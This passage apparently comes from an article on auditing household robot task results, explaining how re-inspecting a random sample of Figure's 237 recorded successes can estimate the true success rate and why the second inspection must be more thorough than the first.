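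A company could estimate how many of its recorded successes are false by having a second person inspect a random sample of the jobs that passed. Suppose someone had checked 30 of Figure's 237 successes, looking under the duvets and unfolding the towels, and found that 3 should have failed. That would suggest that about a tenth of the successes were false, and that the true success rate was about 51 percent instead of 56. With only 30 checks, the true rate could plausibly be from 41 to 55 percent.

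The second inspection has to check more than the first to be useful. To check a wiped counter, the inspector would need to move the toaster and perhaps take a swab. To check a tidied room, they would need to ask the residents whether anything is missing.
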